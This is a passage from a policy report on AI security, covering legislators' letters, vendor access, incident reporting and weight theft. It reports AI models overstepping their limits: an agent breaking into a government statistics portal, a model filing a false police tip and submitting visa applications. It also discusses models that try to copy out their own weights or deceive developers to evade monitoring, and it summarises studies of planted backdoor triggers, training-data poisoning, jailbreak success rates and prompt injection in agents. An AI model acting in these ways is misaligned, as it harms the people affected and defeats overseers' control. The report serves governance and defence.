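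Garbarino and Moolenaar cited this result in the Airbnb letter and concluded that Qwen had "identical structural vulnerabilities" because the same Chinese rules apply to it. That does not follow, since two companies can use different training methods to obey the same rule and get different side effects. The chairmen cited no test of Qwen's code.

They also cited two tests of safeguards. CAISI found that DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8 percent for comparable American models. Cisco got past the safeguards of an earlier version of R1 with every prompt it tried. But it also got past those of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, 96 percent of the time, so the gap CAISI found may depend as much on how carefully a developer trains its safeguards as on the country it works in.

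Such tests mostly measure whether a user can misuse a model. A company that gives an agent access to its systems should worry more about instructions hidden in a web page or an email. CAISI also tested this and found that agents built on DeepSeek's model were about 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American models. This is the strongest published evidence for treating a Chinese model as a security risk, but it concerns a model from 2025 and is little guide to Kimi or Qwen.

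#### Planted triggers

A planted trigger is a word or situation that makes an otherwise normal model behave harmfully. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and other organizations trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. In October 2025, Anthropic and two British institutes found that about 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish after a chosen phrase. An outsider who can publish text on the web might therefore be able to plant a simple trigger.

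There is no publicly confirmed case of a Chinese developer planting a hidden behavior in a released model. Doing so would also be a large risk for the developer, because thousands of outsiders hold copies of the file and could examine it for years. But testing cannot rule out a hidden behavior. If it occurs at random once in 100,000 calls, a company would need about 300,000 test calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If it depends on a secret phrase, even billions of ordinary prompts could miss it.

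A company can still limit the damage by keeping an untested model away from sensitive systems and having people or other tools review its code. For a business that sorts restaurant reviews, these measures make more sense than a general rule against Chinese models. For a developer whose agents can reach model weights, a mistake could do so much damage that it is reasonable to avoid any model the developer cannot fully check, whoever made it.

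#### The federal order on DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order, dated July 24 and made public on October 20, also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology. It does not restrict private use, and agencies will find products built with DeepSeek's technology hard to track, as Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. An AI developer that sells to an agency should expect to be asked which models its product contains, including any that its suppliers built in.

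### Access through a vendor

A developer can know every package and model it runs and still lose control of access through a vendor. The unauthorized users who reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April 2026 reportedly did so through systems that a third-party vendor used for its work. In a letter to the National Cyber Director on May 13, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), 35 House members from both parties described the incident as "not model-weight theft". The users could put questions to the model but did not obtain a copy of it. That access is still serious because the model can find unknown software flaws.

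The members relied on press reports and asked the government to develop a voluntary framework for giving outside defenders early access to such models. The framework would cover how developers secure vendors' environments and revoke access after misuse. Those are the right subjects, but the National Cyber Director does not run Anthropic's vendor accounts, so a legislator who wants to know how well a developer controls such accounts has to ask the developer.

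A count of vendor staff with indirect access to the weights would help, but it would omit staff who can only use an unreleased model. The letter should ask which vendors can reach restricted models, whether each person has a separate account, whether vendors may pass access to subcontractors, and whether the developer can see the activity logs directly. It should also ask how soon a vendor must report a suspected breach, and who discovered the last one.

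The letter should include a separate question about how long it takes to close an account after its owner leaves a vendor. If a developer relies on a review every 90 days to catch departures, an account will stay open for an average of 45 days after its owner leaves. With 20 departures a year across its vendors, two or three unneeded accounts will be open at any given time. If the contract requires vendors to report departures the same day, that number falls close to zero.

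### Evidence from an adequate review

A company that has reviewed its software, outside models and vendors properly should be able to produce:

- a dated software bill of materials for each important system, made by scanning the finished system, with a note of what the scan cannot see
- an inventory of outside models, including those inside suppliers' products, with the version, source, hash and location of each
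- a list of the outside addresses that each model's machines can reach, and a log of blocked attempts
- security test results for the exact versions in use, with the number of trials, a comparison model and a reason for each test not run
- a list of vendor accounts by person and employer, with the date of last use and the time taken to close the ten most recent accounts of people who left
- the result of a drill in which the company replaced a model or cut off a vendor, including how long it took
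- a list of the problems the review found, with the person responsible for each and the date of the fix

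## Preparing an answer and reporting a suspected theft

A company that has done these reviews holds most of the records it needs to answer a letter. It still has to agree on definitions, decide what to publish and make sure every sentence is true. It usually has little time. The nine companies that received the April 2026 letters had 27 days if their deadline was May 26, the date Senator Jim Banks's office published. Anysphere and Airbnb had 14 days to produce documents.

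### From the letter to the signed reply

The work goes best in this order:

1. Preserve the records. The company should stop any automatic deletion that touches the letter's subject, even if the sender hasn't asked for this, because a later subpoena might. It should think broadly about what to keep. State attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve "all potentially relevant documents, data, and communications" about its security breach, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That would include chat messages and the logs of AI agents.
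2. Make one executive responsible for the whole answer. This person needs the authority to get records from every team, and may have to defend the answer before a committee. If each department answers its own part, nobody may notice that security counted contractors as staff and personnel did not.
3. Fix the definitions before anyone starts counting. If a term in the letter is unclear, the company can ask the sender's staff what they meant and keep a note of the reply.
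4. Gather the evidence. Security has the account lists, logs and test results. Personnel has the staff numbers and vetting records. Legal knows what the company has already told agencies, courts and investors, and procurement has the vendors' contracts and staff lists.
5. Mark what is confidential, passage by passage, with a reason for each. A company that stamps every page gives the recipient no way to tell which secrets matter.
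6. Choose between a written reply and a closed briefing, or combine them.
7. Have someone who did not write the draft check it. The checker should trace each number to a record and look for exceptions to every "all" and "never". Suppose a draft says that two people must approve every copy of the weights, and the checker finds an emergency account that one administrator can use alone. The sentence is false even though its author believed it.
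8. Record every promise, with a date and the name of the person who must keep it.

A large developer's misleading reply about its safety framework to a senator acting alone could break California law even where Section 1001, the federal false-statements law, does not apply. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. The ban isn't limited to published documents, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

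### How much to say in public

A detailed public answer can help an attacker. If a company reveals that its monitoring flags any transfer larger than 50 gigabytes, a thief can send a two-terabyte model in 50 pieces of 40 gigabytes each. A vague answer avoids this, but a legislator can't check it or tell from it whether the company's security is good or careless.

Attackers and legislators mostly want different details, so the conflict between disclosure and security is narrower than it looks. An attacker benefits from names, alert thresholds, software versions and unfixed weaknesses, while a legislator needs counts, dates, definitions and test results. For example, a spy who reads that 40 people can copy the weights still has to find out who they are.

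Known gaps are the hardest to handle. A company can usually admit that a gap exists once it has a temporary safeguard in place, and withhold the details until it has fixed the gap. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from documents they must publish, but they must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The rule doesn't apply to letters to Congress, but a company that followed it anyway would let readers judge how much was missing.

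A closed briefing suits details that would help an attacker. Staff can ask follow-up questions, and the company doesn't have to leave a document behind. But without a document, nobody outside the room can compare the briefing with what the company says the next year, which makes it weak evidence. The company should keep its own record of what it said, because Section 1001 covers spoken statements too. The best arrangement is usually a public letter with the figures and a closed briefing on how the controls work.

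Besides spies, companies also worry about plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors reading their answers. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid account of an incident can show such readers what a company knew and when. That is a reason to have lawyers read the answer, but not to leave out all the facts, since a lawsuit or subpoena could expose the underlying records anyway.

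### Trade secrets given to Congress or to an agency

A trade secret keeps its legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so sending one to a Senate office without conditions could weaken the owner's claim. The protection a company gets for a document it sends depends on the recipient.

| | Congress | Federal agency | California's Office of Emergency Services (incident reports under SB 53) |
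|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public demand the document? | No, the Freedom of Information Act does not apply | Yes, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information | No, SB 53 exempts the reports |
| Who decides whether to release it? | The committee or member that holds it | The agency, which must generally notify the company first | The office or the attorney general, who may send it to other state bodies or the federal government |
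| What can happen to an official who leaks it? | Discipline by the House or Senate | Up to a year in prison under the Trade Secrets Act | SB 53 sets no penalty |

An agency is therefore a legally safer recipient than Congress. The company gets a chance to object before release, and an agency official who leaks can go to prison. Lawyers generally read the Trade Secrets Act as not covering Congress, and marking a document "confidential" doesn't bind a committee. The Constitution also protects legislators from lawsuits and prosecution for legislative acts, which include putting a document into a hearing record. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the classified Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court held the next year that the Constitution protected him.

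Committees keep material confidential when they agree to. Under Senate rules, a senator who discloses the confidential business of the Senate or its committees can face expulsion. But a letter to one senator's personal office may not count as committee business. A company should ask in writing for confidential treatment before it sends anything, and agree on who may read the material and what happens to it afterward. It should leave out legal advice, because committees don't consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege, and sharing advice voluntarily can waive the privilege in court.

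Agencies can't use the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to refuse a congressional request, so a secret sent to an agency can still reach Congress. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives extra protection to companies that share technical details of cyber threats with the government. It was close to expiring in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), so a company should check whether it is still in force before relying on it.

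### Two answers to the same question

Suppose the invented company from the worked count of privileged access is answering Question 4, on how many people have such access and how the number has changed. It could write:

> Protecting our model weights is among our highest priorities. We limit access to a small number of authorized staff who need it for their work, and we keep strengthening our controls in line with industry best practice.

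Or it could write:

> On May 15, 2026, 299 employees and 140 vendor staff had direct or indirect access to our model weights. Forty of the employees, down from 90 a year earlier, had direct access, meaning their accounts could read or copy the weight files. We count access as indirect if someone can run code on machines that hold the weights, administer the accounts that control access, or service the machines. These figures omit 70 engineers who can get temporary access with a manager's approval. We have not yet checked our vendors' staff lists against our account records, but we will finish doing so by July 31.

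The evasive answer would be true whether 40 people at the company could copy the weights or 4,000 could. Because it is consistent with any facts, the senators would learn nothing about the company from it.

The specific answer is better evidence because it could be proved wrong. An auditor could repeat the count for May 15 using the same definitions, and a former employee who knew of a forty-first employee with direct access could say the number was too low. In August, the senators could ask whether the company had finished the vendor check. The company also admits something that makes it look worse, which it would have little reason to invent. The answer gives an attacker almost no useful information, since it names no person, tool or threshold.

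The count of people with access is the company's own statement, and even a correct count doesn't show that the controls work. Forty people with badly protected accounts may be a greater danger than 90 with well-protected ones. A legislator who wanted to know whether the controls work would have to ask for the result of an outside test.

### The two notification questions

In Questions 7 and 8, Grassley and Banks asked each company when it would notify the US government of a theft by a Chinese or "foreign-linked" actor, or of its own model trying to send out weights or otherwise threatening national security. Both questions apply as soon as a company "suspects" such an event.

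A company that copied the wording of Question 7 into its policy might never report a theft, because it seldom knows at first who is behind one. More than two years after Google found Linwei Ding's uploads, the courts were still considering whether he meant to benefit the Chinese government. The policy should therefore apply to unexplained copying, whoever seems to have done it.

Suspicion alone is too low a bar for reporting a theft. The invented monitoring system described earlier flags about nine honest people a month, so a company that reported every alert would send more than 100 false reports a year. The company can instead give an investigator a day to look for an innocent explanation for each alert, and report only the alerts that remain unexplained.

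The government has supplied some definitions for Question 8. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from October, uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A near-miss falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A blocked attempt to copy weights would be at least a near-miss, and the agencies tell developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy them.

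However, the agencies do not count an action as uninstructed if an adversary directed it. If a spy hid a command in a web page and a developer's agent obeyed it by sending out the weights, that would be a cybersecurity incident and belong under Question 7. The developer may be unable to tell during the first hours whether the agent acted alone, so one policy, like the one below, should cover both cases.

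| | Suspected theft by a person or group | Attempt by the company's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unapproved copying of weights, encryption keys or secret training methods, or an alert about them that an investigator can't explain within 24 hours | Any attempt to copy or send out weights outside a test designed to provoke it, even if a control blocks it |
| Deadline | First notice within 24 hours of the trigger | First notice within 24 hours of the trigger |
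| Recipient | The FBI, and CISA if someone broke in from outside | CISA, the NSA and NIST, and the FBI if an outsider may have directed the model |
| Content | What the thief copied, when the copying began, when the company noticed, whether it has stopped, what the stolen model can do, and what the company doesn't yet know | The same, plus the model's version, its instructions and every system it reached |
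| Follow-up | An update every three days until the company has contained the problem, then a written account within 30 days | The same, plus a finding on the cause and a test of the repaired controls before the model resumes work |

A one-day deadline is short, but a theft can unfold quickly. The FBI searched Ding's home the day before he was due to fly to Beijing, so a report two days later would have come too late to stop him. With so little time, the first notice will be incomplete. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a statistics portal of the country's Medicare system, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first. A company should have a named contact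 at each agency and test the phone numbers before it needs them.

A notification deadline also doesn't speed up detection. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, when no deadline had started. A useful answer to either question would therefore include how long the company took to detect its most recent incidents and how quickly it then reported them.

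### What companies must already report

Fischer and Presta found in November 2026 that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report that a model has escaped its controls. Existing reporting duties come mostly from states and cover stolen weights poorly.

| Rule | Deadline | Does it cover a spy who steals weights? | Does it cover a model that tries to send out its own weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
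| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only if death or bodily injury results, or the stolen model causes a catastrophe | Without physical harm, only if the model deceives its developer and materially raises catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | Only if harm results | Probably as in California |
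| White House Super Intelligence Force statement, October 9, 2026 | Immediately | Unclear | Probably |

SB 53 lists unauthorized access to, or copying of, a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", but only when it "results in death or bodily injury". A company could discover in March that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model and have no duty to tell California. If the thieves then used the model in an attack that injured someone in November, the duty would begin then, eight months after a warning would have been most useful. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, but the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so quiet spying with a stolen model would meet neither test.

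The law is stricter about deceptive models. A company must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This rule could cover a model that disguised an attempt to copy its weights, but not a human spy who did the same thing.

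A report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later. Officials could not learn from those four items whether the thief still had access, so a developer should include the fuller details in the policy above.

New York's deadline is much shorter than SB 53's, but it starts later. The 72 hours run from when a company determines that an incident has occurred, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. A company that spends three weeks deciding whether an event qualifies could therefore report it later than SB 53 would allow. An earlier version of the act was broader. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes it as covering a compromise of weights that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical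 harm, even if no harm had occurred. Lawmakers then brought the act closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Fischer and Presta say that a similar Illinois law, also effective at the start of 2027, uses essentially the same definition.

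European rules come closer to covering the theft of model weights. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention stolen weights, but the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it does. Companies that sign the code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which someone, or the model itself, copies the weights out. A developer that has signed could give American officials the same notice with little extra work.

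SB 53 also requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they secure unreleased weights, and California can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. If a company added its voluntary policy on reporting stolen weights to its framework, the state attorney general could probably enforce that policy. A senator who received a good answer to Question 7 could ask the company to do this.

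#### From the letter of May 14 to the October instruction

On May 14, 2026, two weeks after the April letters, Banks sent his own letter, without co-signers, asking the administration what the government should require. He addressed it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. He praised their handling of the security threats raised by Anthropic's Mythos model and suggested questions for them to consider.

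Banks asked which incidents AI companies should be "expected or mandated" to report as soon as they discover them. His examples were the theft of an advanced model's weights by China, a model's attempt to send out its own weights, and unexpected behavior that endangers national security. Questions 7 and 8 cover nearly the same cases. He also asked what policies would be needed if a company withheld important information for financial or political reasons, a possibility the April letters did not raise. He asked the officials for a staff-level briefing within 60 days instead of written answers.

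The administration gave a partial public answer in October, after Anthropic reported that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which cites no statute, doesn't define "incident" and sets no penalty. The theft of a model is arguably an incident involving a model, but the task force was responding to things that models had done, and its statement doesn't mention weights.

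The statement also left open where companies should send their reports. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at a meeting a week later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to build a reporting system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A system that covers breaches would fit stolen weights better than the October wording does. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, so the instruction looks more like a strong expectation than a binding directive. A company would still be unwise to ignore it, because the Commerce Department showed in June how quickly it could restrict a model.

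On November 12 the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents, according to an unnamed administration official cited in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). The proposal addresses the fear that federal agencies will use a candid report as evidence against the company that wrote it, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. A company should ask each agency for its terms in writing, preferably before it has anything to report.

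## What the letters have achieved and how stronger measures compare

After a company replies, legislators still have to judge whether the exchange made anything safer. A reply is the easiest result to get and the least useful, since a company can answer and change nothing. The table ranks possible results from least to most valuable.

| Grade | Evidence for it | Often mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
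| 1. A reply | The company's letter, or a committee's account of a briefing | A press statement that the company will cooperate |
| 2. New public information | A fact that outsiders could not have known before | Figures the company had already published |
| 3. A changed practice | Dated records from before and after, preferably checked by an outsider | A new policy or job title |
| 4. A new rule or program | A law, regulation, contract term or funded service | A bill or a recommendation |
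| 5. Fewer losses | Fewer or smaller thefts, after allowing for changes in detection | A year without a known theft |

A letter can skip grades. If eight of nine companies ignored one, for example, their silence would be a good argument for a law.

The letters are meant to reduce losses, but any reduction is very hard to measure because known thefts are rare. If a hypothetical group of companies discovered one serious theft every two years on average, there would be a 61 percent chance that they discovered none in the year after a letter, even if the letter changed nothing. If the letter led them to improve their monitoring, they might discover more thefts. A better measure is to have an outside team try to copy the model weights before and after a security change, and compare how far it gets each time.

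### Changes that would have happened anyway

A change that follows a letter may have other causes. On July 21, 2025, three House chairmen sent four technology companies a letter about subsea cables. Seventeen days later, the FCC voted to bar the use of equipment from listed Chinese companies in new cables. But the FCC had proposed new cable rules in November 2024, and its chairman had announced his plans for the vote five days before the letter.

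The chairmen also raised reports that people in China were helping to service Defense Department systems through Microsoft. Microsoft had said on July 18 that it would stop using engineers in China for that work. Both this change and a new rule were under way before the companies received the letter, so looking only at what happened after July 21 could give the letter too much credit.

A news report can also prompt both a letter and the change that follows it. To check whether the letter caused the change, a legislator can ask the company when it decided on the change and for the document recording the decision. A legislator can also compare recipients with similar companies that received no letter. If recipients cut the number of people with direct access to their weights by 30 percent in a year and the others cut theirs by 24 percent, the letter probably accounts for about six percentage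 points at most.

It is hard to compare companies that received the April 2026 letters with companies that didn't, because the nine recipients included most of the leading American developers. To test whether their letters work, senators could send the next set to a random half of the companies, and to the rest six months later.

### What followed the main letters

| Letters | Highest grade with public evidence | Did the letters cause it? |
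|---|---|---|
| Grassley and Banks to nine AI companies, April 2026 | None apparent | Does not apply |
| House chairmen to four cable owners, July 2025 | A new rule, from the FCC | Probably not, since the FCC had already proposed it |
| House chairmen to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, April and July 2026 | New public information, in a joint report | Largely |
| House members and senators on Chinese memory chips, July 2026 | New public information, about the administration's position | Possibly |

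No reply to Grassley and Banks appears to be public. The companies may have answered privately, but outsiders can't compare the answers or even tell how many companies replied. The senators could fix part of this by listing the companies that replied and publishing the figures those companies did not mark as confidential.

In a letter of May 14, published by Senator Banks's office (2026), Banks asked the administration when companies should have to hand over models or test results, and what officials need to know before a model's release. He sent it six days before the earliest reported deadline for replies to the April letters, so he probably had few replies to draw on. In June, the president offered companies help with vetting. The offer fits Question 9, on useful government support, but the letters were at most one influence, because RAND had recommended wider access to government vetting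 programs the year before.

The inquiry into Chinese models went further. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China obtained documents, written responses and internal evaluation records from companies, as well as briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. They published their report less than seven months after the first letters. According to Smalley, its 12 recommendations include a bill of materials for AI and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

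Those recommendations are not yet rules, and Smalley reported no change in how the three companies use Chinese models. The committees also drew on classified briefings, outside research and the September advisory on distillation. The companies' written responses are not public, so readers can't tell how much of the report depends on them.

The chairmen's own example suggests that the next step can take years. In 2012, the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Some carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Years later, Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace it.

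A hearing can come much sooner. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) refers to earlier letters to Anthropic, Google and the security company Quantum Xchange, sent after Anthropic found that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its models in a largely autonomous cyberattack. Representatives of all three companies testified in December 2025, about three weeks after the letters.

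The letters on memory chips had mixed results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly opposed Apple's plan to buy Chinese memory the month after legislators wrote to him and to Apple. But Apple had asked the administration to approve the purchases, so officials had to take a position anyway. As of November 12, the administration had not put CXMT on the Entity List, one of the House members' main requests.

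### Nvidia and Megaspeed

The best-documented escalation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies AI developers. It has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's AI chips since June 2024, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). American officials suspect that it diverted some of them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation into Megaspeed |
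| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspect the company |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel reportedly emails the Commerce agents on the case |
| October 13, 2025 | Cotton asks Commerce to investigate Megaspeed |
| November 2026 | House chairmen request a briefing from Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, then threaten a subpoena, while other legislators tell agencies to preserve records |
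| December 1 and 3, 2026 | Huang answers questions in the House, then testifies to the Senate Banking Committee |

#### A request for an investigation already under way

Cotton based his letter mainly on a New York Times article published four days earlier. He described nearly empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data center where American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). He did not mention the existing investigation, which the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) have since confirmed began in 2024.

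Nvidia had therefore stopped selling to Megaspeed four months before Cotton wrote. A likelier cause is the May request for records, which came from an agency that can punish violations of export rules. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang also told senators Nvidia had learned Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centers.

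The inquiry's later course is disputed. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report based partly on unnamed officials. According to the Times, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the agents that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents refused to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who reportedly told them to keep following procedure strictly. Some officials thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

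In their joint statement, the two departments wrote that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June inspection. They did not mention the emails or a pause. Both accounts could be accurate, and neither establishes that Nvidia's email caused the transfer, since Justice is the department that prosecutes export crimes. As of December 1, no charges or court filings were public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

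#### The requests of November 2026

Cotton's letter had no obvious effect for a year. Then, in late October 2026, The New York Times reported that American officials believed Huang was the target of a Chinese intelligence operation. The reports concerned his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. He disputes that she was a Chinese agent, and China called the claims smears.

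The legislators' November requests were more specific than Cotton's. In the letter the Senate Banking Committee published, senators told agencies to preserve the August 2025 correspondence between Teter and Kessler. They also wanted any record of a decision about whether to warn Nvidia that it was a target. That request matters to AI developers too, because a company can't defend itself against an operation only the government knows about.

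Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal sent Lutnick their own request to preserve records on the administration's approval of Nvidia chip sales to China and its communications with the company (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They lead the minority party on their committees, so they could not issue a subpoena by themselves. Instead, they cited the criminal penalties for destroying records.

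#### Huang's testimony and denials

On December 3, Huang acknowledged that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", a possibility that he and Nvidia had long denied. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he said the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers. He did not admit that Nvidia had broken the law.

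In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) denied giving Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information. He wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them to China or would do so. After the hearing, Nvidia said he had made clear that it complied with export law. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia.

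Huang said what he believed about sales, so his statement could be true even if a customer had smuggled thousands of chips. Documents would be a better test, and Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator demanded the letters Commerce had sent Nvidia, which could show what the company knew and when. The Banking Committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

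The November letters and the hearings that followed produced new public information. They may also have contributed to changes at Nvidia, which has created a board committee on national security and export controls and the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. But the board had opened its own investigation by November 8, after the press reports, so the letters were not the only pressure on the company. Huang described a system called Fleet Intelligence that helps identify and locate chips, but conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it.

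No new rule had resulted by the time he testified. In their second request, the House chairmen argued for adding four bills to the annual defense bill, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. At least one of the four, on remote access to controlled technology, had passed the House in January, months before the scandal.

### Whether letters are worth sending

Speed is a strong argument for letters. House chairmen wrote to Anysphere 41 days after it released a coding model without disclosing the model's Chinese origin, while a new law usually takes much longer. Letters also take little effort, and asking several companies the same question can reveal a gap that none of them would volunteer. If seven of nine developers admitted that they had no policy for reporting stolen weights, Congress would have good grounds for a law requiring one.

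One criticism of letters is that the companies with the most to hide have the most reason not to answer. The public record on the Grassley and Banks letters supports this, while a subpoena threat got results from Nvidia within weeks. Still, most companies that receive a letter need a working relationship with Congress, and Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash all cooperated with the committees without a publicly announced subpoena.

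Another objection is that nobody checks the answers. The false-statements law deters deliberate lies to a committee investigation, but it doesn't catch honest mistakes. The best response is to ask for existing documents instead of descriptions. The House committees did this with Airbnb and learned enough to write a report. Their inquiry also had more staff time and a clearer threat of compulsion behind it than the April letters did, so the wording of the requests explains only part of the difference in results.

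Letters are also easy to use for publicity. A senator gets press coverage on the day a letter is sent, but little for reading nine replies carefully. At the Nvidia hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren tried to move attention from Huang's private life to export controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But publicity also gives companies a reason to answer. To avoid seeking only publicity, senators could announce with each letter the date they will report what they learned.

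The cost to the recipient is easier to overlook. If ten people spend three weeks on a reply and their time costs $150 an hour, the reply costs $180,000. That is very little for a company the size of Google, but a start-up with 50 employees would have to take a fifth of its staff off other work, possibly including the people who were fixing the weaknesses the senators asked about.

### Who checks stronger measures

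A government order can work much faster than a letter. The Commerce Department's June order changed Anthropic's practice within hours. But according to Senator Warner's office, the senators who questioned the order warned of the "broader harm" that unpredictable interventions can cause. The measures below are more predictable than an emergency order, and most are more demanding than a letter.

| Measure | Who checks compliance | Cost to smaller firms |
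|---|---|---|
| Mandatory US security standards (proposed) | Government inspectors and testers | High, unless the rules vary with risk |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Usually an approved outside assessor, or the agency | High for a small supplier, but a firm can decline the contract |
| Industry certification (proposed) | An outside assessor and an industry committee | Moderate; depends on assessment fees |
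| Government help with vetting and threat intelligence | Nobody, unless the help has conditions | Low, though some information requires cleared staff |
| Voluntary promises to the White House | Nobody | Whatever the firm chooses to spend |
| European Union code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Moderate, with simpler compliance for smaller firms |
| British security guidance | Nobody, for most of it | Low; the guidance is free |

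#### Lessons from seven American regimes

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) compares seven American systems for making private organizations follow security rules. These cover chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, classified information held by contractors, and other sensitive defense information. It identifies four things such a system needs: a capable body to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for failure. A letter from two senators doesn't set security requirements, verify a company's controls, or penalize weak ones.

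The study's evidence on verification bears most directly on letters. For years, the health department relied mainly on health care organizations' assessments of their own security. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic protections for electronic records. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own security until audits in 2019 found that some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. It now requires many contractors to have independent assessments. Companies that answer a letter about their own security are in much the same position as those contractors before the audits.

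Checks can also fail. Mitch and colleagues cite a study in which some automated scanners missed known weaknesses in payment systems, so companies with serious flaws could still receive certificates. The health department at one point had only 60 investigators for more than a million organizations. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to inspect, perhaps a dozen at first, but it would have to compete with them for scarce experts.

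A binding rule may not last either. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and its authority to enforce the rules expired in 2023.

The researchers could not determine which of the seven systems provides the best security, because few data on security performance are public. The lack of proof that letters reduce thefts is therefore not a fair reason to dismiss them. The stronger argument for mandatory standards is that inspectors can find a missing control before a thief does.

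#### Mandatory standards, contracts and certification

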